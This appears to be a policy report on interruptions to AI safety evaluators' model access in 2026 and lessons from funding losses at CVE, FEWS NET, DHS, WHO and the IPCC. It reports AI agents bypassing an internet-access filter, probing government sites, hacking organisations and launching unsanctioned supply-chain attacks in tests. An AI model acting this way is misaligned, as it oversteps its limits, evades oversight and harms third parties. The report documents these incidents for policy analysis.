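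Anthropic stopped outside testing of its models' hacking ability just after its models had hacked three organisations, when outsiders had most reason to want more evidence. It made the decision alone, despite its obvious interest in the matter. In Anthropic's favour, the halt covered only cyber evaluations, and AISI paused its own riskiest ones too. The two pauses overlapped, so it is hard to say how many tests Anthropic's halt alone prevented. AISI could at least use Mythos 5 for the simulations at some point before it published the investigation on 23 October.

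OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training, evaluation and other work with its most capable models wherever they could use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Accounts of the trigger differ. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. AP linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts could be right, since the summer incidents may have made OpenAI less willing to tolerate another in September.

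A model without tools can still answer questions, so OpenAI could have kept checking whether a model would explain how to make a weapon. But tests of hacking or of long autonomous tasks generally need tools. These tests are the most likely to show that a model is dangerous and the most likely to cause harm. OpenAI's own evaluators were the first to lose them, and outside evaluators would have lost them too if the pause applied to them.

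OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It had probably resumed by mid-November, when it gave METR the job of examining its largest reinforcement learning run. By the start of December, AISI had also published tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a simulated network for hours at a time.

Within about two months of stopping its tests, OpenAI was letting in four groups of outside assessors, and it did so under pressure. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI also said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord.

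### How Britain lost access

The British case was different because Anthropic kept supplying the model to others. On 1 September it launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved members of Project Glasswing, the group it had formed after launching the original Mythos model. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

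ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never left AISI out of its pre-release tests before. In June, AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AISI also could not test Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary customer, as it can with a model on general sale.

A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared a new trend in which AISI would no longer get the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had not yet confirmed it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion, so it had commercial as well as legal reasons to avoid another fight with Washington.

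Members of Parliament were already having trouble getting answers from AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, had asked for a meeting in July. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that the institute had only just replied and had offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, sent Byrne a letter that month about Mythos 5.1. ITPro quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear at the model's release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

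De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as writing that the institute's relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". That was a fair defence, but AISI couldn't judge whether Mythos 5.1 was such a jump without testing it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had told the American centre to stop publishing in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

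An unnamed senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, and of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Either American agencies had finished with those models first, or the policy was newer than the official claimed.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro understood the request to cover these models. If so, AISI could presumably still use them as a customer after launch, but with safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

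### How access came back, and what is confirmed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day Narayan said AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

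| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's announcement | On the record |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Unnamed American and British officials | Well supported, though it rests on anonymous sources |
| The White House caused the Mythos 5.1 refusal | British officials' suspicions and the Telegraph's account | Plausible but unproven |
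| AISI lost early access to OpenAI's new models | Inference from the White House request | Unconfirmed |
| The White House reversed its request | The Telegraph's report | Fits what Narayan said, but rests on one newspaper |
| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan's statement | On the record, with only Gemini 4 Argon named |

Narayan's example is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and Politico's report concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that he also said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so this was the closest any of them came to admitting that there had been something to negotiate.

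Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of its reversal. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published, and the Telegraph's report came 40 days after the model's launch. Either delay is long for evaluation work, because test results go out of date quickly.

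Evidence published since then suggests that AISI regained access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December it released results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one it had tested in September, with its safeguards disabled. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. AISI's October investigation used Mythos 5, which the institute had before the dispute, and Narayan's statement doesn't show whether AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1.

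These gaps are hard for the public to spot because the British government doesn't list the models AISI has. After Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in a written answer of 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Ministers may have good diplomatic reasons for this secrecy. In September the public found out about the gap only because Anthropic announced its restriction and officials talked to newspapers.

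### The arguments for and against going first

The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders. If American agencies use it first, they can repair some of the flaws before more people learn how to exploit them. Each additional tester also raises the chance of a leak.

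That is a reasonable argument for a short delay but a weaker one for keeping a model from AISI in particular. AISI has an agreement with the American centre to share research and testing, and a developer can keep its model on its own servers while AISI tests it. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist of AISI, said in October that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from AISI removes one of the smaller risks of theft.

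The delay also matters more if the developer doesn't wait for AISI to test the model before releasing it. If American agencies used all 30 days that Trump's June order allows and the developer released the model on the 31st, AISI could start testing only after the release decision its tests were supposed to inform.

AISI's July incident would have given the White House another argument. Mythos 5 had launched an attack on real people from inside a British government test, so an American official could fairly have asked whether AISI was ready for a stronger model. The reported explanations don't include this argument. It would also have been awkward to make, because the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations raised the same question about Anthropic.

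Britain replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. A criminal can use an American model against a British hospital, and the hospital is safer if someone has warned it. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on hacking, gave companies this kind of warning about Mythos because AISI had seen the model early. Americans also benefit from AISI's testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and when a developer fixes one, it protects users everywhere.

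The British argument shows that AISI should have access, but not that it must have it on the first day. A two-week wait would do little harm if the release were delayed too. Britain also had interests that had little to do with safety testing. Minval Politika reports that officials were worried about the economic damage if the country fell behind in access to the best models.

On balance, the White House had a decent case for getting access to a model like Mythos 5.1 first, as long as it set a short and predictable limit on how long others had to wait. Politico's report mentions no such limit. AISI therefore had no date to plan around, and its wait ended only after lobbying.

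### What AISI could still test

AISI continued to publish on OpenAI's models throughout the dispute. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It would have lost this access if OpenAI had treated Astra as Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1. Because the tests were fully simulated, AISI could study this behaviour without repeating its July incident.

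The Zero Energy results in December were more alarming. In this test, AISI connects a model to a fictional company's network without giving it a login. The model has to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research division, without hints. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

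The results don't mean that the models could break into any company, because the network was small, with no cloud services or human defenders, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, and thinks the models could do better with more money, better software around them or a person to steer them.

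Based on this test, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, did not go as far as saying that AI could reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. The centre could give this warning because OpenAI had supplied both models. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but only if those companies agree. If Anthropic's best model does better on the test than OpenAI's, British organisations may not learn this from their government.

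AISI can still test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without anyone's permission. On 12 October, a day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the safety practices that AISI thinks developers need most urgently. It named the American centre as a partner and said that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It would be unwise for the institute to sound threatening while its access to closed models depends on voluntary agreements.

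### Lost by decision

None of these interruptions happened because an evaluator ran out of money. Stan reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its budget was intact when Anthropic didn't give it access to Mythos 5.1. The extra £120m promised in October couldn't have bought access either, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to anyone outside the United States.

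A decision to withdraw access is easier to reverse than a budget cut. If AISI had lost half its staff in September, it would have needed a year or more to replace them, whereas it could resume testing as soon as a developer restored its access. That is why the interruptions lasted weeks. But whoever withdrew access can do so again at any time, and an evaluator can't prepare for that by saving money, as it can for the loss of a grant.

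Evaluators had little say in when access returned. Anthropic and OpenAI decided when to end their own pauses, and the US government decided when to lift the June restriction and, according to the Telegraph, the British one. Narayan was able to lobby because he represents a close American ally. A small nonprofit or the government of Kenya would have had much less leverage.

Access may also return on different terms. Leicht's August essay *Locked Down* observed that American moves to control AI often get "half-reverted" but that "something usually sticks". The British episode fits that pattern so far. AISI has models to test again, but an American official has described it as settled policy that the US government reviews them first, and the June order gives the government a way to do so. Nothing made public in October ruled out another request when the next Mythos model is ready.

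British politicians have begun to discuss legal powers. In June a peer asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, and the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. But in November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British regulation. A law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would help if a company was merely reluctant to give access, but much less if America banned the export, because a company that can't legally share a model with foreigners can't sell it in Britain either.

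## What happened when the main funder left other shared monitoring systems

Some older monitoring systems have lost most of their funding, which has not yet happened to any of the large AI evaluators. Like the evaluators, these systems produce information that many people use but few pay for.

The United States was the largest funder of five other shared monitoring systems that make a useful comparison: a catalogue of software flaws, a famine warning network, a programme of household surveys, the World Health Organization and the UN's climate science panel. In each case, it cut off the money or came close to doing so.

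### The catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a hospital's scanning tool, the software maker's repair notice and a government warning can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme. The US government has paid for it since it began in 1999, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides the money under a contract worth $57.8m, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*.

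On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding for the vulnerability catalogue would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that the website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new entries after 16 April. The catalogue would have become less useful every day, because defenders most need to know about the flaws they haven't repaired yet. CISA extended the contract on the night of 15 April, hours before it was due to lapse.

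Matt Hartman, then the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been no interruption and no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". If he was right, a system that defenders use worldwide came within hours of freezing even though its funder still wanted to pay for it.

Within a day, members of CVE's board announced a foundation meant to run the programme with money from more sources. In May, the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, which it had already been developing under an EU law. But neither had to replace the American money, so it is unclear whether they could have. The European database also draws on CVE's entries, so it would have lost one of its main sources if CVE had stopped.

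The US has since continued to fund and control the CVE programme. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, argued that CISA should lead the programme in future. In January 2026 the programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the contract extension ran out, according to an article reposted on longform.social (2026). But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board couldn't see the new contract.

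Some board members remained worried. That spring, Katie Noble of Intel said funding and the "human glue" holding the programme together were still large problems, according to IT Brew's *The industry's beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that Congress has considered a proposal to write the programme into law, but officials warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt. The House had not voted on the proposal by August.

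The workload is also growing, partly because AI models such as Claude Mythos have become good at finding flaws. CVE had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by 18 September, and one forecast was for about 96,000 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). A flat budget therefore now pays for less work on each entry.

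### Famine warnings

The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985 in response to a famine in Ethiopia (GBH, *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan*, 2025). Its analysts combine satellite images, crop reports and market prices to forecast hunger about eight months ahead in more than 30 countries (Kent, *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*). USAID, the American foreign aid agency, funded the network and hired contractors to run it. In 2024 USAID used the forecasts to choose towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains for food airdrops.

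On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office, USAID ordered the famine early warning system's main contractor to stop work. The website went offline on 29 January, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts*, or on 30 January, according to Chase-Lubitz (2025), in *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*. Users had no time to prepare, and they lost access to old reports as well as new ones, although keeping old reports online costs very little.

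The US Geological Survey, a partner in the network, put some of the material on its own site. Its programme manager told the news outlet Context that this was "in no way a replacement or replication" of the original, according to the article on Eco-Business. Aid agencies could also use the hunger map of the UN's World Food Programme and the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, an international system for grading food crises. But aid workers and other experts regard FEWS NET as better than both, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). One reason is that governments often don't want anyone to declare a famine in their country, and a system that lets them influence the data loses credibility.

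The US government restarted FEWS NET after about six months, and no outside funder took it over. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* describes a gradual restart, with management due to pass to the State Department. FEWS NET called the shutdown "a brief pause" and promised to restore full coverage in the coming months. Six months is a long pause for a system that forecasts eight months ahead, because a forecast six months late leaves only two months to buy and ship food.

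Coverage of some countries later lapsed. In early August 2026 Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs the charity Refugees International, found no recent report on the site for Somalia, where about 6.5 million people were short of food. A regular briefing on 14 August also left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The Trump administration had cut aid to all three, and Konyndyk thinks it didn't want its own system to document the damage. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On 31 August it told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

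Konyndyk's explanation is plausible but unproven. Still, the episode shows that restoring a system's funding doesn't settle who decides what it publishes. The American AI centre had the same problem that summer, when it could test models but had to stop publishing most of its results.

### Household surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are interviews with thousands of households about births, deaths, illness and medical care. The programme has helped more than 90 low- and middle-income countries run these surveys since 1984. Wilmoth, who directs the UN's Population Division, says they supply 57% of the data the UN uses on under-five deaths in the least developed countries, and 80% to 90% of all the input data for some countries (PRB, *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, 2026).

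USAID provided about 41% of the money for individual surveys between 2018 and 2024. For every dollar it put in, other donors and the countries themselves put in $1.46, according to *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026). But USAID was the main funder of what all the surveys have in common, such as the standard questionnaire, the quality checks and the public archive. ICF, the American company that runs the programme, had a five-year USAID contract worth $236.8m, or about $47m a year, according to *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026).

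From late January 2025, ICF's staff could no longer approve new users of Demographic and Health Survey data, according to *When health data go dark* (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025). Malawi, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe had finished their interviews but not yet released the full results. The US administration then terminated the programme in the week of 24 February, according to Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* (2025).

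ICF kept the archive running with its own money. In July the Gates Foundation, which had not expected the termination either, gave $39m over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4m. If Bloomberg's grant covers the same three years, the two foundations provide about $14m a year, or 30% of what USAID's contract was worth a year. The grants took five months to arrive, which is fast for grants of this size but a long time for employees to go without pay.

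The programme listed 25 surveys as under way when it closed in March 2025 and 15 in May 2026. It therefore kept 60% of the surveys with 30% of the contract money. This comparison overstates the recovery, because host countries and other donors had always paid for part of the surveys, and some countries never needed American money. ICF also cut other work, pausing a revision of the core questionnaire and ending partnerships with research institutes in Malawi and Cameroon. The DHS Program says its user forum can stay open only without staff moderation. However, some of the missing surveys may have finished.

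The archive, at least, has recovered well. In the first three months of 2026, 5,677 users in 124 countries downloaded its data, according to Short Fabic's *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Short Fabic works for ICF and has reason to present the archive favorably, but she acknowledges that having one funder and one operator makes it vulnerable. The Gates grant ends in 2028. In May 2026, a foundation official said that efforts to attract more donors had had limited success and that he didn't know what would happen after the grant ended.

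The US might return as a funder. By November 2026 the State Department had invited applications for health grants worth up to $1.43bn, and one of its twelve calls covered population surveys, according to KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*. The department had not announced any awards.

### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks outbreaks, sets health standards and advises governments on which strains of influenza to put in vaccines. The US gave it about $1.28bn over 2022 and 2023. *The re-emergence of a data desert for maternal survival* puts the loss from the American withdrawal at over 20% of WHO's budget. Press reports at the time usually put it at 18%. The figures differ partly because American contributions varied from year to year, and most were voluntary grants rather than membership dues.

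The US exit from WHO was, on paper, by far the most orderly of the five. When the US joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with a year's notice. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. But within a week of the order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told its staff to stop working with WHO. WHO therefore had time to plan for the loss of money but almost none to plan for the loss of American experts. The US also left owing about $260m in dues.

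Small programmes that relied entirely on American money were in danger first. In March 2025 WHO warned that its network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories faced imminent shutdown. The US had been paying the whole cost, about $8m a year.

In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, which would bring in about $90m a year if everyone paid, or 14% of what the US used to give. Donors also pledged at least $210m at the same meeting, and China promised $500m over five years. If all of this were new money and the $210m were spread over two years, the total would be about $295m a year, or 46% of what the US used to give. The true figure is probably lower, because the pledges may overlap and other rich countries were cutting their health aid.

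WHO therefore cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3bn to $4.2bn, and said in November 2025 that it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Some donors may also have gained influence. In *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are 'losing the argument'*, Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) cites research suggesting that growing reliance on the Gates Foundation skews WHO's agenda. WHO denies that donors slant its work.

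### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate research for governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, so its own budget is only several million dollars a year. In 2017, the first Trump administration moved to end US contributions, which had been about $2m a year, roughly a third to a half of the total.

That November, President Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the whole gap, and Britain said it would double its contribution. Other governments seem to have replaced most or all of the money within about a year. The panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, as planned, and completed a full round of reports by 2023. The US resumed its payments under President Biden.

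The second Trump administration withdrew people as well as money. In February 2025 it kept American officials, including the NASA scientist who co-chaired one of the panel's three working groups, away from a planning meeting in China. NASA also ended a contract for staff who supported that group. In January 2026 Trump ordered the US to leave the panel.

American scientists can still take part. In 2025 a group of universities began nominating authors for the next reports, as the government had done before. The universities can do this because the panel also accepts nominations from observer organisations, but they don't get a government's vote when the panel approves a report.

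### Comparing the replacement rates

| | American share before the cut | Notice | First thing to fail | How much others replaced | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CVE** | All of the central contract | One day | Nothing, though new entries were about to stop | Nothing, because the US extended the contract that night | Funded by the US under a contract the board can't see |
| **FEWS NET** | Effectively all | None | The website, including old reports | Almost nothing. The US restarted it after six months | Running, with gaps in coverage over the summer |
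| **Household surveys** | About 41% of survey costs and most of the shared work | Effectively none | Approval of new data users | About 30% of the contract's yearly value, after five months | 15 surveys under way in May. The main grant ends in 2028 |
| **WHO** | Roughly a fifth | A year for membership, days for staff | Contact with American experts | 14% from higher dues, and at most about 46% with pledges | Smaller, with the US outside |
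| **IPCC, after 2017** | Between a third and a half | Months | Nothing visible | Probably most or all, within about a year | Working, though the US has ordered its own exit |

Other funders fully replaced the American money only at the climate panel. CVE and FEWS NET survived mainly because the US government reversed its decision or completed the paperwork. A claim that a system recovered can therefore mean either that others replaced the funder or that the funder came back, and in the second case the system is as dependent as it was before.

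All five systems are also well known. Journalists reported their troubles, and donors heard about them. Smaller systems may have closed without anyone outside their field noticing, so typical replacement rates could well be lower than these.

Family planning funding provides a broader measure. The US supplied 43% of all donor governments' funding in 2024, then cut its contribution by about $556m, to $24m, in 2025. Other governments' combined funding also fell, from $780m to $751m, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025*. The replacement rate was therefore about minus 5%. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2025* reports that only Norway increased its funding.

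This result counts against the theory of partial replacement, in which the remaining funders give more when one leaves, but it isn't a clean test. The theory assumes that nothing else changes, and in 2025 several European governments were cutting their aid budgets for their own reasons. KFF also counts only donor governments, so foundations and the affected countries may have replaced some of the lost funding. And because governments set their budgets in advance, one year may have been too short for them to respond.

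Studies that follow many organisations usually look at what happens when a new funder arrives, rather than when one leaves. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), examined more than 8,000 American charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, mostly because the charities put less effort into fundraising rather than because donors lost interest. If the effect also works in reverse, a charity that loses a grant can recover a good deal of money by fundraising, provided it has fundraisers, some savings and donors with money to give.

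### What predicts replacement

The size of the funding gap seems to matter. Other funders probably replaced most or all of about $2m a year at the climate panel, 30% of $47m a year for the household surveys, and between 14% and 46% of $640m a year at WHO. One European government could cover the first sum without objections at home. But these are only three cases, and even small gaps aren't always filled without prompting. The measles laboratories needed only $8m a year, and WHO still had to warn that they might close.

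Whether other funders were in trouble at the same time probably mattered more. In 2017 the US cut one small payment while European budgets were fairly stable, and Macron could win some praise by covering it. In 2025 the US ended thousands of grants at once, and nearly everyone who lost one turned to the same few governments and foundations. Something similar happened on a smaller scale after FTX collapsed, when the largest remaining funder of AI safety became more selective.

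When a main funder leaves, a strong interest in the information helps if the interested party can also pay. The Gates Foundation spends a great deal on child health in poor countries and needs to know how many children are dying there. Families in Somalia need famine warnings much more, but they cannot pay for them. Software companies have both money and a strong interest in CVE, yet they left the US government to fund the main contract for 25 years because each could use the catalogue whether it paid or not. They might have acted if the contract had lapsed, but CISA extended it first.

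A rescue also costs less when people with the needed skills already work elsewhere. The climate panel's authors already had jobs at universities and institutes around the world, so a new funder had to pay for little more than meetings and a small office. Many software companies already assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. By contrast, national statistical offices often relied on ICF to turn the household interviews they conducted into clean, comparable data. ICF told Jerving that it wants this work to depend less on individual experts, which suggests that the work had depended on them heavily.

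The effect of a ready substitute is harder to judge, because it limits the immediate harm but can also make a rescue look less urgent. A substitute may also depend on the system it is supposed to replace. The European database depends partly on CVE, and the UN's estimates of child deaths, which cover every country, are largely built from the household surveys for the poorest countries.

Five cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors contributed, especially when four are from the same period and all had the same main funder. Small sums and widely held skills also tend to occur together, as they did at the climate panel, so their effects are hard to separate.

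### What money could not restore

Money was the easiest input to replace, because the Gates Foundation could pay ICF's bills without training in survey methods. Staff were harder to replace. ICF brought back some of the people it had lost, but "not everybody for sure", one of its executives told Jerving. Those who had found other jobs took with them years of knowledge about which questions people misunderstand and which errors to look for.

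Some of the missing data can never be collected. A survey team that returns in 2027 can ask a mother about all her past births, so it can still count many of the children who died in 2025. But it can't measure what a child weighed in 2025 or test whether she had malaria then. A long series also loses value if the new survey asks different questions, because a change in the results may reflect the wording, so the shared questionnaire matters even to countries that pay for their own interviews.

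Legal rights can block a rescue even when people have the money and the data. When the programme closed, many researchers had copies of the household survey files on their own computers. But they had signed agreements not to share the files, and Abdel Ghany and colleagues warn that those agreements still apply. Volunteers at the Data Rescue Project saved summary figures and maps, but Khaki and colleagues say these can't replace the individual answers researchers need for their own analyses. Countries own the data from their surveys, and some have since passed laws on national statistics that may require new agreements.

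Rights that come with membership are even harder to replace. A foundation can pay WHO what the US used to pay, but it can't order the CDC to share what it knows about a new virus. California joined WHO's outbreak response network in January 2026, just after the US left WHO. Its health officials now have direct contact with WHO, but the state can't take the US seat or speak for federal laboratories.

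With a few months' notice, ICF could have sent each country its files, arranged a second host for the archive and finished the surveys closest to completion. It began looking for organisations to host copies of the archive only in May 2026, more than a year after the termination. Short Fabic told Jerving that the American government had been such a reliable supporter that few people had thought about the risk before 2025.

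### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When a private developer withdraws access to a closed model, an outside donor can't replace it, because no other organisation has a copy to offer. The older systems observe things that exist whether or not a particular funder takes part. If one team stops measuring rainfall in Somalia, another can buy the satellite images, and if ICF closes, someone else can interview households in Nigeria.

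The older systems also need permission, but usually not from just one party. A government can ban a household survey or block its results, which leaves a gap in that country's data, but the rest of the programme continues. WHO faced a problem closer to the one in AI in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, complaining that poor countries supplied viruses and then couldn't afford the vaccines that companies made from them. More money for WHO's laboratories wouldn't have produced Indonesia's samples. Governments didn't agree on a framework for sharing viruses and the benefits from them until 2011. In the meantime, researchers could still study related viruses from other countries, whereas testing one company's AI model reveals much less about another's.

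AI evaluators also have less time to replace lost funding than survey teams do. Most countries run a full household survey only every few years, so a good team can make up a five-month delay. Anthropic released three Mythos models within five months in 2026, and replacement funding that came as quickly as the Gates Foundation's could have arrived after all three releases.

The source of replacement money also matters more in AI, because the companies with the most money to spare are often the ones whose models need testing. The Gates Foundation may have influenced what the household surveys measure, but it has no obvious reason to want child deaths miscounted. The government that funded FEWS NET had a milder conflict of interest than AI companies do, because accurate famine reports could embarrass it.

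The older cases are a better guide to what would happen if a government cut an institute's budget but not its access. AISI planned to spend about $89m in 2025/26, nearly twice the yearly value of the household survey contract. If foundations replaced 30% of that, AISI would have about $27m a year. That could pay for a core team and the maintenance of its public software, but AISI would probably have to give up projects as large as Zero Energy. It would also need legal authority to accept the money, and its staff would need security clearances they could keep without a government employer.

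The comparison works best for open-weight models. If the US centre stopped examining Chinese open-weight models, a foundation could hire some of its staff, rent computers and test the same models without needing anyone's permission. It would lack any classified information the centre had, and might take months to rebuild the tests.

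## Arrangements that bind suppliers or replace them

AI evaluators can prepare for a withdrawal sooner than ICF did, because most of their suppliers haven't left yet. Lawmakers and funders can make it harder for a supplier to leave, evaluators can save in case one does, and other teams can learn to do the same work. Evaluators can't arrange much of this alone. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes their power relationship with the companies as lopsided.

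### Legal duties to give access

A law could require a developer to give a named evaluator access to its model before selling it. The law would have to specify the version, whether the safeguards are off, and how much time and usage the evaluator gets. Otherwise a company could comply by offering three days of black-box access. The EU can already demand access to models on its market.

The duty would take up some of developers' staff time and might delay a launch. The government would also need enough testers to use its rights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory pre-release tests by the US centre. Like the NSA bill, the proposal would let developers go ahead with a release if the testers missed their deadline.

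If five developers each released a model every two months, there would be 30 models a year to test. A team of six that needs 20 working days for each model and works 240 days a year can test 12. Two teams would miss six models. Three teams could test them all if the releases were evenly spaced, but that would take 18 people, which is probably more than half the US centre's staff.

A British law that made access a condition of sale would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which wasn't on sale in Britain, but it could have helped with the models that went on general sale in September. The White House had made a request, which was not legally binding, and a company with a legal duty to Britain would have had a good reason to refuse it.

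The best objection is that the developer's home government can override the duty with an export ban. Governments could promise each other access by treaty, which would be harder to break than a company's promise. An informal agreement probably isn't enough. The White House made its request despite an April 2024 partnership between AISI and the American institute that, according to AISI, included sharing access to models.

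A treaty wouldn't be permanent either. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left it in 2020, after giving the required six months' notice. Six months' notice would still be far better than the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had in June 2026.

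### Notice periods and reserves

A supplier can promise in a contract or grant agreement to continue for a fixed time after announcing that it will leave. The longer the notice, the less an evaluator has to save. If it depends on one funder, the reserve it needs is:

monthly cost × (months to find a replacement − months of notice)

An evaluator with 40 staff at $350,000 each spends $14m a year, or about $1.17m a month. If it needs eight months to find a new funder and the old one gives three months' notice, it needs a reserve of about $5.8m to cover the other five months, but it would need no reserve if the old funder gave eight months' notice.

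Notice would have helped most with the famine warnings and household surveys, and it costs the departing funder only a few more months of payments. But a funder in serious trouble may break its promise, as FTX's Future Fund did. Paying in advance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as FTX's grantees found.

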